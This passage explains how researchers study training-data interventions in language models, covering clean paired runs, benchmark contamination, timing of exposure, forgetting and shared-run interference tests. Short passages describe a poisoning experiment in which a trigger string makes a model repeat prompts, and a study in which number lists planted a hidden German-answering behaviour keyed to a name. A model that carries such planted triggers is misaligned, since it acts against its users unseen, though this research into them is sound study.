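Researchers can also pair every repeat with its own clean run. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) did this in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, a study of audits that look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. They continued training Pythia-160m, a 160-million-parameter model, for 400 steps on ordinary text mixed with items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. For each of five seeds, they also trained a clean continuation with the same background text, data order and number of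 steps.

They injected 200 items, with four copies of each, and held back another 200. The items took one of four forms: exact copies, paraphrases, copies with the words in a different order, or answers alone. For every seed, the researchers measured how much more familiar the injected items were to the model than the held-back ones, based on its loss. They then subtracted the same gap in the clean continuation:

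D = (injected − held back, contaminated model) − (injected − held back, clean model)

D is in units of the standard deviation between items in the clean model. Its average over the five seeds was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for reordered words and −0.01 for answers alone.

In the contaminated models, the items whose answers had leaked scored 0.19 units higher on familiarity than the held-back ones. The clean models, which had not trained on the answers, showed about the same gap, so contamination did not cause it.

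Pairing also reduces noise if the two models in a pair tend to be lucky or unlucky together. With equal noise in both and a correlation r between their scores, the variance of the difference is

2s²(1 − r)

If the correlation between paired runs is 0.9, pairing reduces the standard error by 68% compared with unpaired runs. If there is no correlation, pairing doesn't reduce the standard error, and it makes the confidence interval somewhat wider on average because five pairs provide less information about the size of the noise than ten separate runs. With five pairs, the paired method gives a narrower 95% confidence interval on average only if the correlation is above about 0.3.

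This correlation depends on how sensitive the checkpoint is. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, copies of the most sensitive checkpoint were making almost unrelated updates after 200 steps, even though they received the same batches. Updates to copies of the stable checkpoint differed by only 4%. Matched pairs should therefore help most when the branches start late or run briefly, as in the audit study.

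The order of the four forms was the same for all five seeds, but this does not pass the usual 5% threshold in a sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference. The probability of getting five out of five by chance is 1/32, or 3.1%, and correcting for the three comparisons between neighbouring forms raises it to 9.4%. Six seeds with the same order would have been enough. Shihab and colleagues also warn that the forms had unequal doses, partly because only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed their quality checks.

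All five seeds started from the same public checkpoint, so averaging their results reduces the noise from the 400 steps of further training, but not the effect of that training's interaction with the original Pythia run. The researchers limit their conclusions to this model, benchmark and number of copies.

They also distinguish the injected share, which is the proportion of a benchmark that they put into the training data, from the audited share, which is the proportion of exposed items among those they later test. Suppose they inject 200 questions from a benchmark of 1,000, then audit the model on 100 of those and 100 held-back questions. The injected share is 20% and the audited share is 50%. The two have to be equal only if the audit covers the whole benchmark.

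Researchers can change the audited share without retraining by choosing a different mixture of questions. This shows how much exposure an audit needs to detect contamination in that model. Measuring the effect of a larger leak requires new branches with different injected shares, because training on more questions might also change the model's answers to the others. Even hundreds of audits of one branch, each with a different mixture, are results from a single training run.

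## How does the branch point change the answer?

A late branch takes less compute than an early one and is usually less noisy, but it measures a different effect. Training on the same test items can raise a finished model's score by a few points or by many, depending on when in training they appear.

The time of exposure matters, rather than the branch point itself. If a branch leaves the baseline at 30% of the run but gets its first test item at 60%, it is an ordinary clean run until then, so it should match a branch that left at 60%, apart from chance. Most experiments start the exposure at the branch point because clean steps in between would only use extra compute.

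### Four changes at once

When researchers inject the text later in training, the learning rate is usually lower and the model has already learned more. Fewer tokens remain in which the model can forget the text, and the text makes up a smaller share of all its training so far. The table shows the three changes we can calculate for the translation study, which used 325 billion training tokens.

| Exposure | Learning rate (share of peak) | Tokens already seen | Tokens left |
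|---|---|---|---|
| Early (30%) | 79–81% | 97.5 billion | 227.5 billion |
| Middle (60%) | 35–41% | 195 billion | 130 billion |
| Late (90%) | 2–12% | 292.5 billion | 32.5 billion |

Kocyigit and colleagues do not state the final learning rate of their cosine schedule. The lower figure for the learning rate is based on a decay to zero, and the higher figure is based on a decay to a tenth of the peak. Neither accounts for the warm-up.

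Between the early and late exposures, the learning rate falls to less than a sixth of its earlier value, and the amount of remaining training falls to a seventh. The amount of past training triples, so the same dose is a third as large relative to it. If the early and late branches finish with different scores, any of these changes or the model's growing skill could be the reason.

### Early, late and uniform exposure

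The largest immediate effects in the translation study came from early exposure. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a hundred copies of the full German–English pairs early in the run, its German-to-English score jumped to about 70 BLEU. It fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps, most of the remaining run. The clean model finished at 33.59, so a gain of about 6 points remained.

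Late exposure caused a smaller spike but a larger final effect. That branch finished at 47.56, 14 points above the clean model. Uniform exposure, with the copies scattered between the 30% and 90% marks, caused no sharp spike and tended to give the highest final score. Kocyigit and colleagues found that these patterns generally held for other language pairs, other doses and the smaller model.

They suggest that early spikes are higher because the learning rate is higher then, so each batch moves the weights further. The strength of uniform exposure is harder to explain. Some of its copies arrive while the learning rate is high, and others arrive when the model has little time left to forget them. Spacing the copies out may also help the model remember them.

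Gradient clipping is another possible cause. Many training programs limit the length of the gradient to a maximum c, and replace any longer gradient g with

g × c/‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is its length. If a batch contains a lot of unusual text, its gradient may exceed the limit, and clipping then shrinks the whole update. Kocyigit and colleagues mention this when they discuss the unseen 2024 tests, where uniform exposure also gave the largest improvement. Clipping may have muted the effect of test data that arrived all at once, and the same could be true of the leaked tests. Their limit of 5% test items per batch makes this less likely. A record of the gradient lengths in each branch would show how often clipping occurred.

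A late branch takes little compute, but it overstates the final effect of a single early leak. Kocyigit and colleagues warn that studies based on fine-tuning or extended pre-training may exaggerate the effect of contamination for this reason. However, the copies in a real leak are likely to be scattered, and a late branch with the same number of copies would probably underestimate the effect of that kind of leak.

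On the unseen tests, by contrast, the spike was highest after late exposure, despite the low learning rate, and the final gains were also larger. With a hundred copies of the full pairs, late exposure raised the larger model's scores on the 2024 tests by an average of 2.5 BLEU points, compared with 1.3 for middle exposure. (These averages come from the study's tables and leave out English to Japanese.) The researchers suggest that a model with more training behind it learns more general lessons from good translations. If so, moving the branch point changes both the memorized part of a gain and the part that transfers, and you can't tell from the total gain how much each part changed.

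### How quickly the effect fades

Bordt and colleagues measured forgetting in a model with 124 million parameters. They counted its training in units of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by the developers of the Chinchilla model. They inserted benchmark questions between the first and second units, then continued training on clean text. After one more unit, the model still did better on the inserted questions, however often they had been repeated, than on the held-back ones. After five more, or 100 tokens per parameter, the difference in accuracy had disappeared, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

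The model needed new text to forget the leaked questions completely. When the researchers trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the difference in loss between leaked and held-back questions levelled off above zero. A branch that repeats a small sample of background text may therefore exaggerate how long contamination lasts.

In the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 87% of the initial gain disappeared within 13% of the remaining training. Accuracy on two of the four benchmarks no longer differed significantly from the clean model's, and about 2 points of inflation remained on each of the others. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo model forgot in a very similar way but needed fewer tokens, in proportion to its smaller size. This suggests measuring the time available for forgetting in tokens per parameter.

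By that measure, the two models in the translation study had very different amounts of time to forget. After the 30% mark, the smaller model had about 228 tokens per parameter left and the larger one only 28. After the 90% mark, the figures were 33 and 4. If the results on benchmark questions also apply to translation, the smaller model had enough time to forget an early leak completely, and the larger one did not. Part of the larger model's greater inflation could then come from its shorter training relative to its size. To test this, researchers could train both models on the same number of tokens per parameter after the exposure.

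The learning rate also affects how fast a model forgets. AdamW shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a process called weight decay, and this gradually removes the direct contribution of old updates. If ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the weight-decay setting, the share of an update from step t₁ that remains at step t₂ is

(1 − ηλ at step t₁ + 1) × … × (1 − ηλ at step t₂)

With λ = 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. With a learning rate a tenth as high, 74% remains. A lower learning rate therefore preserves more of what the model learned before, but it also weakens the effect of new text.

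Bordt and colleagues tried four weight-decay settings and found that stronger decay made the model forget faster. At every setting, the model forgot faster than the formula predicts, so they treat the formula as a rough upper limit on how much the model still remembers. By this estimate, the finished OLMo-7B model has probably forgotten the examples from the first 40% of its training. The formula is only a guide, because models also forget without weight decay and an early batch can influence all later training.

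The same researchers found support for the idea that spacing helps. In models that saw the questions at random times, inflation was lowest for questions whose copies came early on average. It was highest for questions whose copies had an average position near the middle, higher even than for those whose copies came late. The researchers attribute this to even spacing. But copies that all arrive near the middle have the same average position as copies spread over the whole run, so this test does not fully separate spacing from timing.

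### Learning rate or a more experienced model?

An early and a late branch with equal time to forget could still differ, because the later model has a lower learning rate and has learned more. Chang and colleagues separated these two causes in their 2024 experiments with invented facts, which none of the checkpoints could already have known. They continued training OLMo-7B from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase.

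The researchers tracked the log probability of the words that completed each fact. If ℓ₀ is its value before the first injection, ℓ_max its peak after the last one, and ℓₜ its value t steps after that peak, the share of the gain that the model keeps is

R = (ℓₜ − ℓ₀) / (ℓ_max − ℓ₀)

R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the gain has gone. Chang and colleagues call its decline a power law, but the line they fitted is logarithmic:

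change in R ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁)

Each doubling of the number of steps therefore removes about the same share of the original gain. The loss is fastest at first, so extrapolating linearly from a short branch would overestimate how quickly the model forgets.

For passages repeated word for word, the forgetting rate a was 0.26 at the first checkpoint, 0.25 at the second and 0.20 at the last. The last checkpoint forgot more slowly because its learning rate was lower, not because it had trained longer. When the researchers gave all three checkpoints the same constant learning rate, the advantage disappeared.

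The immediate gain from an injection did not grow significantly with more prior training either, even at the constant rate. The result held for paraphrased facts and for conclusions that required combining several facts. In the translation study, by contrast, late exposure led to the largest immediate gains on unseen tests. The tasks may explain the difference, because an invented fact is new to any model, while good translations can improve a skill the model already has.

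The last of these checkpoints was only about 60% of the way through OLMo-7B's training, so the experiment did not cover the final stage, when the learning rate becomes very low. When the researchers reduced the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model gained more from each injection but forgot faster. Using smaller batches in the branches to save computation would therefore change the result.

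### Six endings for one model

Injected text can also change how a model responds to later training, even if it has little effect on the model's behaviour at first. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started six branches from an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint trained on 49 billion tokens. Each branch trained on 500 million tokens from a different source: educational web text, differently filtered web text, discussions of values and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful requests, with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

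All six models then went through the same two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned from 100,000 examples of instructions and responses, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they learned to favour the better answer in each of 60,000 pairs. This stage used preference data meant to improve general helpfulness, and it made the models refuse harmful requests less often.

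The researchers call this loss refusal erosion. If R is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, then

erosion = R after fine-tuning − R after DPO

Protection is the web-text branch's erosion minus another branch's erosion, so a positive value means the other branch kept more of its refusals.

After fine-tuning, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text branch 88.2%. DPO then reduced refusals by 32.2 points in the web-text branch and 24.0 in the safety-text branch, so the safety-text branch lost 8.2 points less. Across the three tests, this protection ranged from 3.3 points on AdvBench to 16.2 on XSTest. The mathematics, values and filtered web branches showed no consistent protection, but the synthetic educational text helped on some tests.

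The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests that merely looked risky, so it hadn't become better at telling them apart from harmful ones. The standard deviation of 0.9 points for the protection comes from three repeats of post-training. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the 500-million-token continuations with new seeds, so this figure leaves out any chance differences from that stage. A similar result with a Pythia model makes it less likely that chance explains the whole effect.

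The researchers also applied post-training directly to the original checkpoint, without the extra 500 million tokens, and its refusals fell by 37.8 points. Compared with that model, the safety text would have appeared to reduce the drop by 13.8 points, but ordinary web text also reduced it by 5.6 points.

Another control tested whether the safety text had to come last by training two branches on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three tests, refusals fell by 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 when it came first. Both branches started from the same checkpoint, so order is the likely cause of the difference. In this experiment, less than one token of web text per parameter removed most of the benefit, whereas forgetting the heavily repeated benchmark questions took up to 100 tokens per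 parameter. A forgetting rate measured for one kind of effect may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

### Later branches and smaller doses

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison between web text and safety text at two later checkpoints, again with 500 million tokens. These results use all the test prompts, including some that overlapped with the safety text, so the first figure is slightly higher than the 8.2 above.

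| Training before the branch | Injected text relative to past training | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The researchers attribute the decline to the falling relative dose, but the later models had also learned more. They therefore ran a second control, which kept the branch point at 49 billion tokens and reduced the amount of injected text. The effect was still clear with 50 million injected tokens (0.1% of past training) but almost disappeared with 5 million (0.01%).

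This control shows that a smaller dose weakens the effect even when the starting model stays the same. It can't separate the effect of the dose relative to past training from that of the absolute dose, because both fell by the same factor. A better test would inject 5 billion tokens at the 504-billion-token checkpoint, which would restore the relative dose to about 1%. If protection returned to around 9 points, the relative dose would explain the decline. If it stayed low, the model's longer training would be a more likely cause. The safety collection contains only 219 million different tokens, though, so the model would have to see each one more than 20 times.

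The later results are also uncertain. The protection of 3.0 points at the middle checkpoint has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds. If there were three seeds, as in the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 14 points. The true effect could be zero or as large as at the first checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, both models refused almost every AdvBench request even after DPO, which left little room for a difference on that test.

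The learning rate may matter less here than in the translation study. Lu and colleagues list a single rate for the continuations in their main experiment. If they also used it at the later checkpoints, a falling rate can't explain the decline.

### Can late exposure stand in for early exposure?

Researchers could save a lot of computation if a late branch gave the same answer as an early one. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tested the related question of whether developers with a small specialist dataset should mix it into pre-training or save it for fine-tuning. The team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% of the text from a 300-million-token collection of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection, stopping when the model no longer improved on held-out specialist text.

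In these experiments, models trained on the specialist data from the start had lower loss on the held-out text than models trained on it only during fine-tuning. The difference was 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Mixing general text into the later training, a common way to prevent forgetting, helped the other models but did not close the gap.

Late exposure within pre-training worked better for a smaller dataset. DatologyAI took a clean model at 180 billion tokens and trained it on 20 billion more, 1% of them from a 30-million-token music collection. After fine-tuning, this model did better than the models that had seen the collection from the start. Too much repetition would explain part of this, since a 1% share of the whole run means 67 passes through the collection. But the late branch also did better than a model trained with a 0.1% share from the start, which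 gives the same number of passes as the late branch, about seven. Its advantage therefore did not come only from fewer passes.

With a collection of 3 million tokens, the late branch made 67 passes over the text and also overfitted. With the full 300 million tokens, early mixing worked well, and its advantage over fine-tuning alone grew as pre-training went on. The best time to add the text therefore depends on how often it has to repeat. These results all come from specialist text that the models had never seen, so they are better evidence about transferable learning than about inflated scores from leaked test items.

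DatologyAI's late branch also came early in its learning-rate schedule. The cosine schedule was designed for 2 trillion tokens, but training stopped after 200 billion, so the learning rate was still about 98% of its peak when the branch began. At the same relative point in the translation study's training, it had fallen to between 2% and 12% of its peak.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that such a difference can reverse the result. In one experiment, the researchers pre-trained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on another 21 billion tokens, 10% of them mathematical. They varied only when the mathematical text appeared. When the learning rate fell throughout the continuation, the model learned more mathematics if this text came earlier, mixed with web text, but when the rate stayed constant,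 it learned most if all the mathematical text came at the end.

When the learning rate falls during training, earlier text produces larger updates, but the model has more time to forget it. When the rate is constant, earlier text loses that advantage, so text shown last has the most effect. The same reversal occurred with a different type of model and with other amounts of mathematics. A finding about whether early or late exposure matters more therefore applies only to the learning-rate schedule used.

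### Schedules that suit branching

Cosine schedules make it hard to compare branch points. The learning rate is different at each point, and the schedule depends on the planned length of the run, so a branch that stops early ends before its learning rate has fully decayed.

Researchers can instead hold the learning rate constant after the warm-up and lower it only in a short final phase. They can then start branches from different points at the same rate and finish them at different times. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026), a report on models for online shopping, describes starting the final decay from saved checkpoints and restoring the optimizer state each time. The three reported measures improved by 3% to 8% during this phase, between steps 78,000 and 98,000, although some of the improvement may have come from the additional training rather than the lower rate.

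*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a more detailed recipe. The researchers added a decay phase about 20% as long as the constant phase, with the same batch size and optimizer settings and no new warm-up. If s is the completed fraction of the decay phase, the learning rate is

peak × (1 − √s)

It falls quickly at first, to 29% of the peak by the halfway point.

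In that study, each decay phase started from the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text, so the decay could start at different steps for different conditions. This makes sense when the aim is to find the best model for each condition. In a contamination experiment, however, the clean and contaminated branches should begin the decay at the same step.

Suppose researchers expose a model to test items at step 40,000 and want to know the effect in models that finish at 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000 steps. With cosine schedules, each length needs its own baseline, because the learning rate at step 40,000 depends on the planned end. The three baselines take 240,000 steps and their contaminated branches take 120,000, for a total of 360,000. With a constant learning rate followed by a 10,000-step decay, all three lengths can share one baseline. The clean run and its three decay phases take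 120,000 steps, and the contaminated branch and its three decay phases take 80,000, for a total of 200,000.

The learning rate schedule can also change the effect of the dose. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared a constant learning rate with schedules that began to decay at four different points. The earlier the decay began, the fewer repetitions it took to raise the loss on held-out text, and it took the most repetitions at a constant rate. The researchers suggest that a model fits repeated examples more closely when the learning rate is low. An experiment that compares 1, 10 and 100 copies may therefore give a different curve under another schedule.

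A constant rate removes only one of the four differences between branch points. The others need their own controls:

| Difference | How to control it |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Use the same constant rate at every branch point, as Chang and colleagues did in their control. |
| Time to forget | Test every branch after the same number of tokens per parameter. |
| Relative dose | Increase the injected text in proportion to past training, and compare this with a fixed dose. |
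| Prior learning | Keep one branch point and vary the order or dose, as Lu and colleagues did. |

### Scores after exposure and at the end

Researchers should report the score both right after the exposure and at the end of training, because the two scores can support opposite conclusions. In the German-to-English results, early exposure looks worse than late exposure right after the exposure, but much less harmful at the end of training. The first score measures how strongly the model reacted to the test items, and the second measures how much inflation remained.

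Each score should be compared with the clean model's score at the same step. "Right after" also needs a definition, since the effect of a batch can keep growing for several steps. Chang and colleagues took the highest value within 50 steps. Picking the highest of many noisy values makes the gain look slightly larger, so the clean model's score should be picked the same way. Measuring both models after the same fixed delay would also avoid this problem.

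The refusal experiment shows that even two scores may miss an effect. The web-text and safety-text branches differed by only 1.3 points after fine-tuning, but by about 7 points in the opposite direction after DPO. Post-training can also bring back contamination that seemed to have faded, so a model may still remember the test even if it scores close to the clean model at the end of pre-training.

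## Can several interventions share one run?

Branching still needs a separate continuation for every condition. Bordt and Pawelczyk tried a design that uses less compute, in which one training run contains many experiments and researchers measure a different outcome for each. This works only if the experiments don't affect one another's results, which Bordt and Pawelczyk checked using short branches.

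### Ten experiments in one model

Researchers ran ten experiments in a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data.

| Experiment | Tokens changed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | 26 million | Find how much text the model needs to learn invented facts |
| Mathematical reasoning | 180 million | Measure what synthetic school problems teach |
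| Benchmark contamination | 106 million | Measure the effect of leaked questions |
| Memorization patterns | 246 million | Compare marker tokens that reveal memorized text |
| Verbatim memorization | 1.1 billion | See if the model can complete passages removed from its data |
| Gaussian watermarks | 210 million | Detect training text marked with random noise |
| Poisoning | 235 million | Plant unwanted responses to a trigger string |
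| Forgetting curves | 19 million | Track how fast single batches fade |
| MUSE-News | 152 million | Supply news articles for later research on unlearning |
| Random replacements | 1.5 billion | Swap ordinary text for other ordinary text |

The total overstates how much the training data changed. About 2.6 billion of the tokens came from the same collection as the rest of the training text, so a different shuffle could have put them in the run. The other 1.1 billion make up only about 0.5% of the data. Bordt and Pawelczyk don't report results for the last two experiments in the table. Another research group designed the random replacements without knowing the details of the other nine experiments, as a first trial of sharing a run between groups.

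The clean reference was the original OLMo-2-1B after a matching final decay of its learning rate. The researchers also ran the ten experiments in models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reached the same conclusions. In the contamination experiment, the model's accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher on questions it had seen four times than on held-back ones, and 19 points higher on questions it had seen 144 times. In the poisoning experiment, a trigger string made the model repeat the user's prompt. The model also completed 74.4% of 1,000 passages word for word, although the researchers had removed every exact copy from its training data. Many of these passages were software licences and other standard text.

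The replications are only moderate evidence that the experiments didn't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk wanted to reproduce the earlier conclusions rather than the exact numbers, because their model was different. If the other nine experiments had reduced the effect of 144 copies from, say, 25 points to 19, the replication would still have counted as a success.

The ten experiments did little damage to the model's general ability. On 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, the clean model scored 55.51% and the model with the experiments 55.15%. The standard error of each score is about 0.5 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The loss on ordinary text was also almost the same (2.6088 and 2.6100). But two experiments could still affect each other's outcomes without changing these averages.

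### When are experiments independent?

Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments. In words, an experiment's outcome has the same distribution whichever other experiments are in the run. The definition compares distributions because outcomes vary by chance even between repeats of the same run.

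To measure the effect of experiment i on its own, researchers would normally compare a run that contains only this experiment with a clean run. If the experiments are independent, they can use the shared run instead:

effect of i = Yᵢ(all experiments) − Yᵢ(no experiments)

One shared run and one clean run are then enough to estimate all ten effects.

Statisticians make a similar assumption, called no interference, when they estimate the effect of a treatment. They assume that treating one person doesn't change another person's outcome. A vaccine trial breaks this assumption if vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours from infection. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people then understates the vaccine's benefit. In a shared training run, interference occurs when one intervention changes the measured outcome of another.

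Experiments that share a run can interfere with each other in several ways. One experiment may insert text that another needs to keep out. Two of the ten experiments drew text from the same pool that supplied replacements for the removed passages, so Bordt and Pawelczyk searched the data of all the other experiments to make sure that none of it put those passages back. Two experiments may also teach related skills. For example, mathematics exercises may help a model answer leaked mathematics questions.

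Another experiment could also interfere with the knowledge experiment by changing how much text it inserted. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the model's knowledge of the invented facts, then inserted more texts if the model was behind a target and fewer if it was ahead. If another experiment had helped the model learn facts, the program would have inserted less text. The researchers would have underestimated how much text the model needs, even if its final knowledge was on target.

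Giving different test questions different doses within a single experiment requires the same assumption. Bordt and colleagues removed 29,756 of the 33,410 questions from Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, to eliminate near-duplicates. They compared a clean model with one so heavily contaminated that it scored over 97% on the leaked questions. On 10,000 questions that neither model had seen, the contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%, so any interference was small.

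In the worst case, interference makes it impossible to recover individual effects from one run. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) studies audits that include or leave out many training examples at random, train once, and then guess which examples were included. It gives the example of a program that takes a list of zeros and ones and outputs only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Changing any single input changes the output, but if the inputs are random and there are more than two, someone who sees only the output can guess any one of them no better than chance. Training a language model is much less extreme, but Keinan and colleagues also found interference to be a major obstacle in audits of a widely used method for private training.

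### Testing for interference with short branches

Ten experiments can be combined in 1,024 ways, far too many to train. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore developed a shorter test that uses checkpoint branching:

1. Start from an intermediate checkpoint. They used the public OLMo-2-1B checkpoint at step 100,000, with its optimizer state.
2. Train one branch for each experiment. Each branch ran for 100 steps, with data from that experiment in place of about 1% of the tokens.
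3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments in every branch, and subtract the outcomes without any intervention.
4. Train one more branch with the data from all the experiments, and measure the same outcomes.

For n experiments, this test produces an n-by-n table, plus a row for the combined branch. It didn't suit the verbatim-memorization experiment because the checkpoint had already trained on the passages used, which left nine experiments. Ten branches of 100 steps each add up to 1% of the main run's length. Their software, *Pretrain Experiments*, can run these continuations from a single configuration file.

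Suppose researchers want to combine three experiments. One adds a mathematics test to the training data, another adds invented facts, and the third adds mathematics exercises. The table shows made-up results, in percentage points relative to the clean model.

| Data in the branch | Mathematics test | Invented facts | New exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test | +12 | 0 | +1 |
| Invented facts | 0 | +20 | −1 |
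| Exercises | +5 | +1 | +15 |
| All three | +16 | +20 | +15 |

The values on the diagonal (12, 20 and 15) are the effects of each experiment on its own outcome. If chance can change a score by up to 2 points, the only clear sign of interference between single experiments is the 5-point gain on the mathematics test from the exercises. In the combined branch, the score on the leaked test rises by 16 points instead of 12, which confirms the problem. A shared run would overstate the effect of the leak, so the exercises and the leaked test should go in separate runs. The invented facts could share a run with either.

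Bordt and Pawelczyk first tried the test on ten common benchmarks, where they expected to find interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, even though the ARC-Easy text made up only about 0.15% of the tokens in that branch. Scores also rose more, on average, when the model trained on all ten benchmarks than when it trained only on the one being tested. The researchers suspect that the benchmarks contain similar questions.

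Tests showed no significant interference between the nine experiments. The combined branch also gave results close to those on the diagonal. The conclusion was the same with a checkpoint from step 1,000,000 and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

However, the test could have missed small effects. To measure chance variation, the researchers trained the model for 2,000 steps on unchanged data and evaluated it every 100 steps. They counted a change as significant only if it was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of these 20 scores. If the scores are normally distributed, this gap averages about 3.7 standard deviations. The threshold avoids most false alarms, but interference that shifts an outcome by two or three standard deviations would usually go unnoticed.

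### What the test can miss

The rows for single experiments show how experiment j changes outcome i when experiment i is absent. The definition of independence concerns whether j changes that outcome when i is present, so these rows don't test it directly.

Two changes to the training data can have a large effect together that testing each one separately would miss. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned a name found only in the first set. The ordinary lists alone had no such effect.

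The combined branch can detect this kind of interaction, including one that requires three or more experiments. It also tests whether each experiment has the same outcome when combined with all the others as it does alone, which is what matters most for a shared run. If an outcome differs, the researchers need further branches to find out which experiments are responsible. If two interactions cancel out, the shared run's result is still correct, but leaving out one of the experiments in a later run could change it.

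But the combined branch doesn't reproduce the shared run's conditions at a smaller scale. With about 1% of the tokens from each experiment, it replaced roughly a tenth of the training text, compared with 1.8% in the main run. A tenth is also twice the share at which the loss on ordinary text began to rise.

The branches were also very short, so the test could miss interference that builds up slowly. Bordt and Pawelczyk found similar patterns with 50, 100 and 500 steps, but they report this comparison only for the benchmarks, and even 500 steps is 0.5% of the run.

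A high dose over a short period can also hide interference that would occur at a low dose. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that learning can change abruptly as the share of knowledge-rich text in the training data changes. Suppose two experiments add similar text to the full run, and the model needs both additions to learn a skill. At the higher dose used in the test, 1% of either text might be enough on its own. Both branches would then show the skill, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that each experiment would also work alone in the full run and that their effects merely overlap.

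Some effects depend on the whole training set. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found that removing the examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack made other, previously safe examples vulnerable. Bordt and Pawelczyk cite this as a reason short continuations may not show what a model would memorize from a different training set.

Wei and colleagues checked for interference over full training runs. They trained their perturbed Hubble models on data that included text for research on copyright, privacy and test contamination. They also trained three more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, adding only one of these types of text to each model's data. On the relevant tests, each behaved like the model trained with all three types. This check used the actual doses and could detect slow effects that a 100-step branch would miss.

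It took three extra training runs, though, and compared only broad groups of data. Wei and colleagues consider it impractical to test every interaction. Their results also suggest that changes within a group can affect each other. They inserted some WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form and others as completed sentences. The more copies of the multiple-choice questions they inserted, the less accurately the model answered those questions in sentence form. An experiment on one format could therefore distort the results of an experiment on the other if both used the same questions.

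The evidence supports sharing a run when the changes are small and affect unrelated behaviour. Bordt and Pawelczyk similarly recommend the method for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data, and warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or replace a large part of the training text.

### One shared run or separate branches?

A shared run is most useful for several small, unrelated experiments. Adding another experiment to the run requires almost no extra training, whereas each separate branch needs its own training. The experiments can also start at the first step, so researchers can keep a passage out of the entire run.

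Sharing a run also reduces the compute needed to repeat the experiments with a new seed, because one more shared run and one more clean run repeat them all. However, all the results within a run come from the same model, so they aren't ten independent checks on the effects of chance.

Developers can include experiments in a model they plan to release. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters whose training data included book passages inserted between 1 and 128 times. The developers measured memorization by comparing how closely each model reproduced these passages with how closely it reproduced passages it had never seen, so they didn't need to train a clean copy of either model. Neither model reproduced the inserted passages more closely than the unseen ones.

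Researchers need separate branches to test the same items at several doses, because one model can't train on a question exactly once and also exactly a hundred times. In one run, they can instead assign different questions to different doses, as in the contamination experiment above, but this requires many questions that don't affect one another.

The translation study would have been hard to fit into one run. Dividing its 9,491 cleaned WMT items among the 36 main conditions and a held-back group would leave about 256 items per group, or roughly 20 for each of the 13 language pairs, which is too few for a reliable BLEU score. The conditions would also have interfered with one another, because leaking full source-target pairs improved the larger model's translations of unseen text too. In a shared run, this improvement could have hidden the much smaller effects of leaking only the source sentences.

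Large changes to the data also need their own branches, because they can affect every outcome. So do experiments whose outcome is a measure of the whole model, such as its loss on ordinary text. If that loss rises in a shared run, researchers can't tell which of the ten experiments caused it.

The two designs work well together. Researchers can use short branches to find experiments that seem independent and put those in one shared run. They can then branch from a saved checkpoint of that run to test several doses of one intervention. The clean continuation for those branches should keep the data from all the other experiments, so that only the intervention differs.

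If two interventions might interfere, four longer branches can measure the interaction. One branch gets neither intervention, two get one each, and the fourth gets both:

interaction = Y(A and B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither)

The result is zero if the effects of A and B add up. B may still interfere with A by shifting the outcome measured for A by the same amount whether or not A is present. Comparing Y(A and B) with Y(A) shows this shift.

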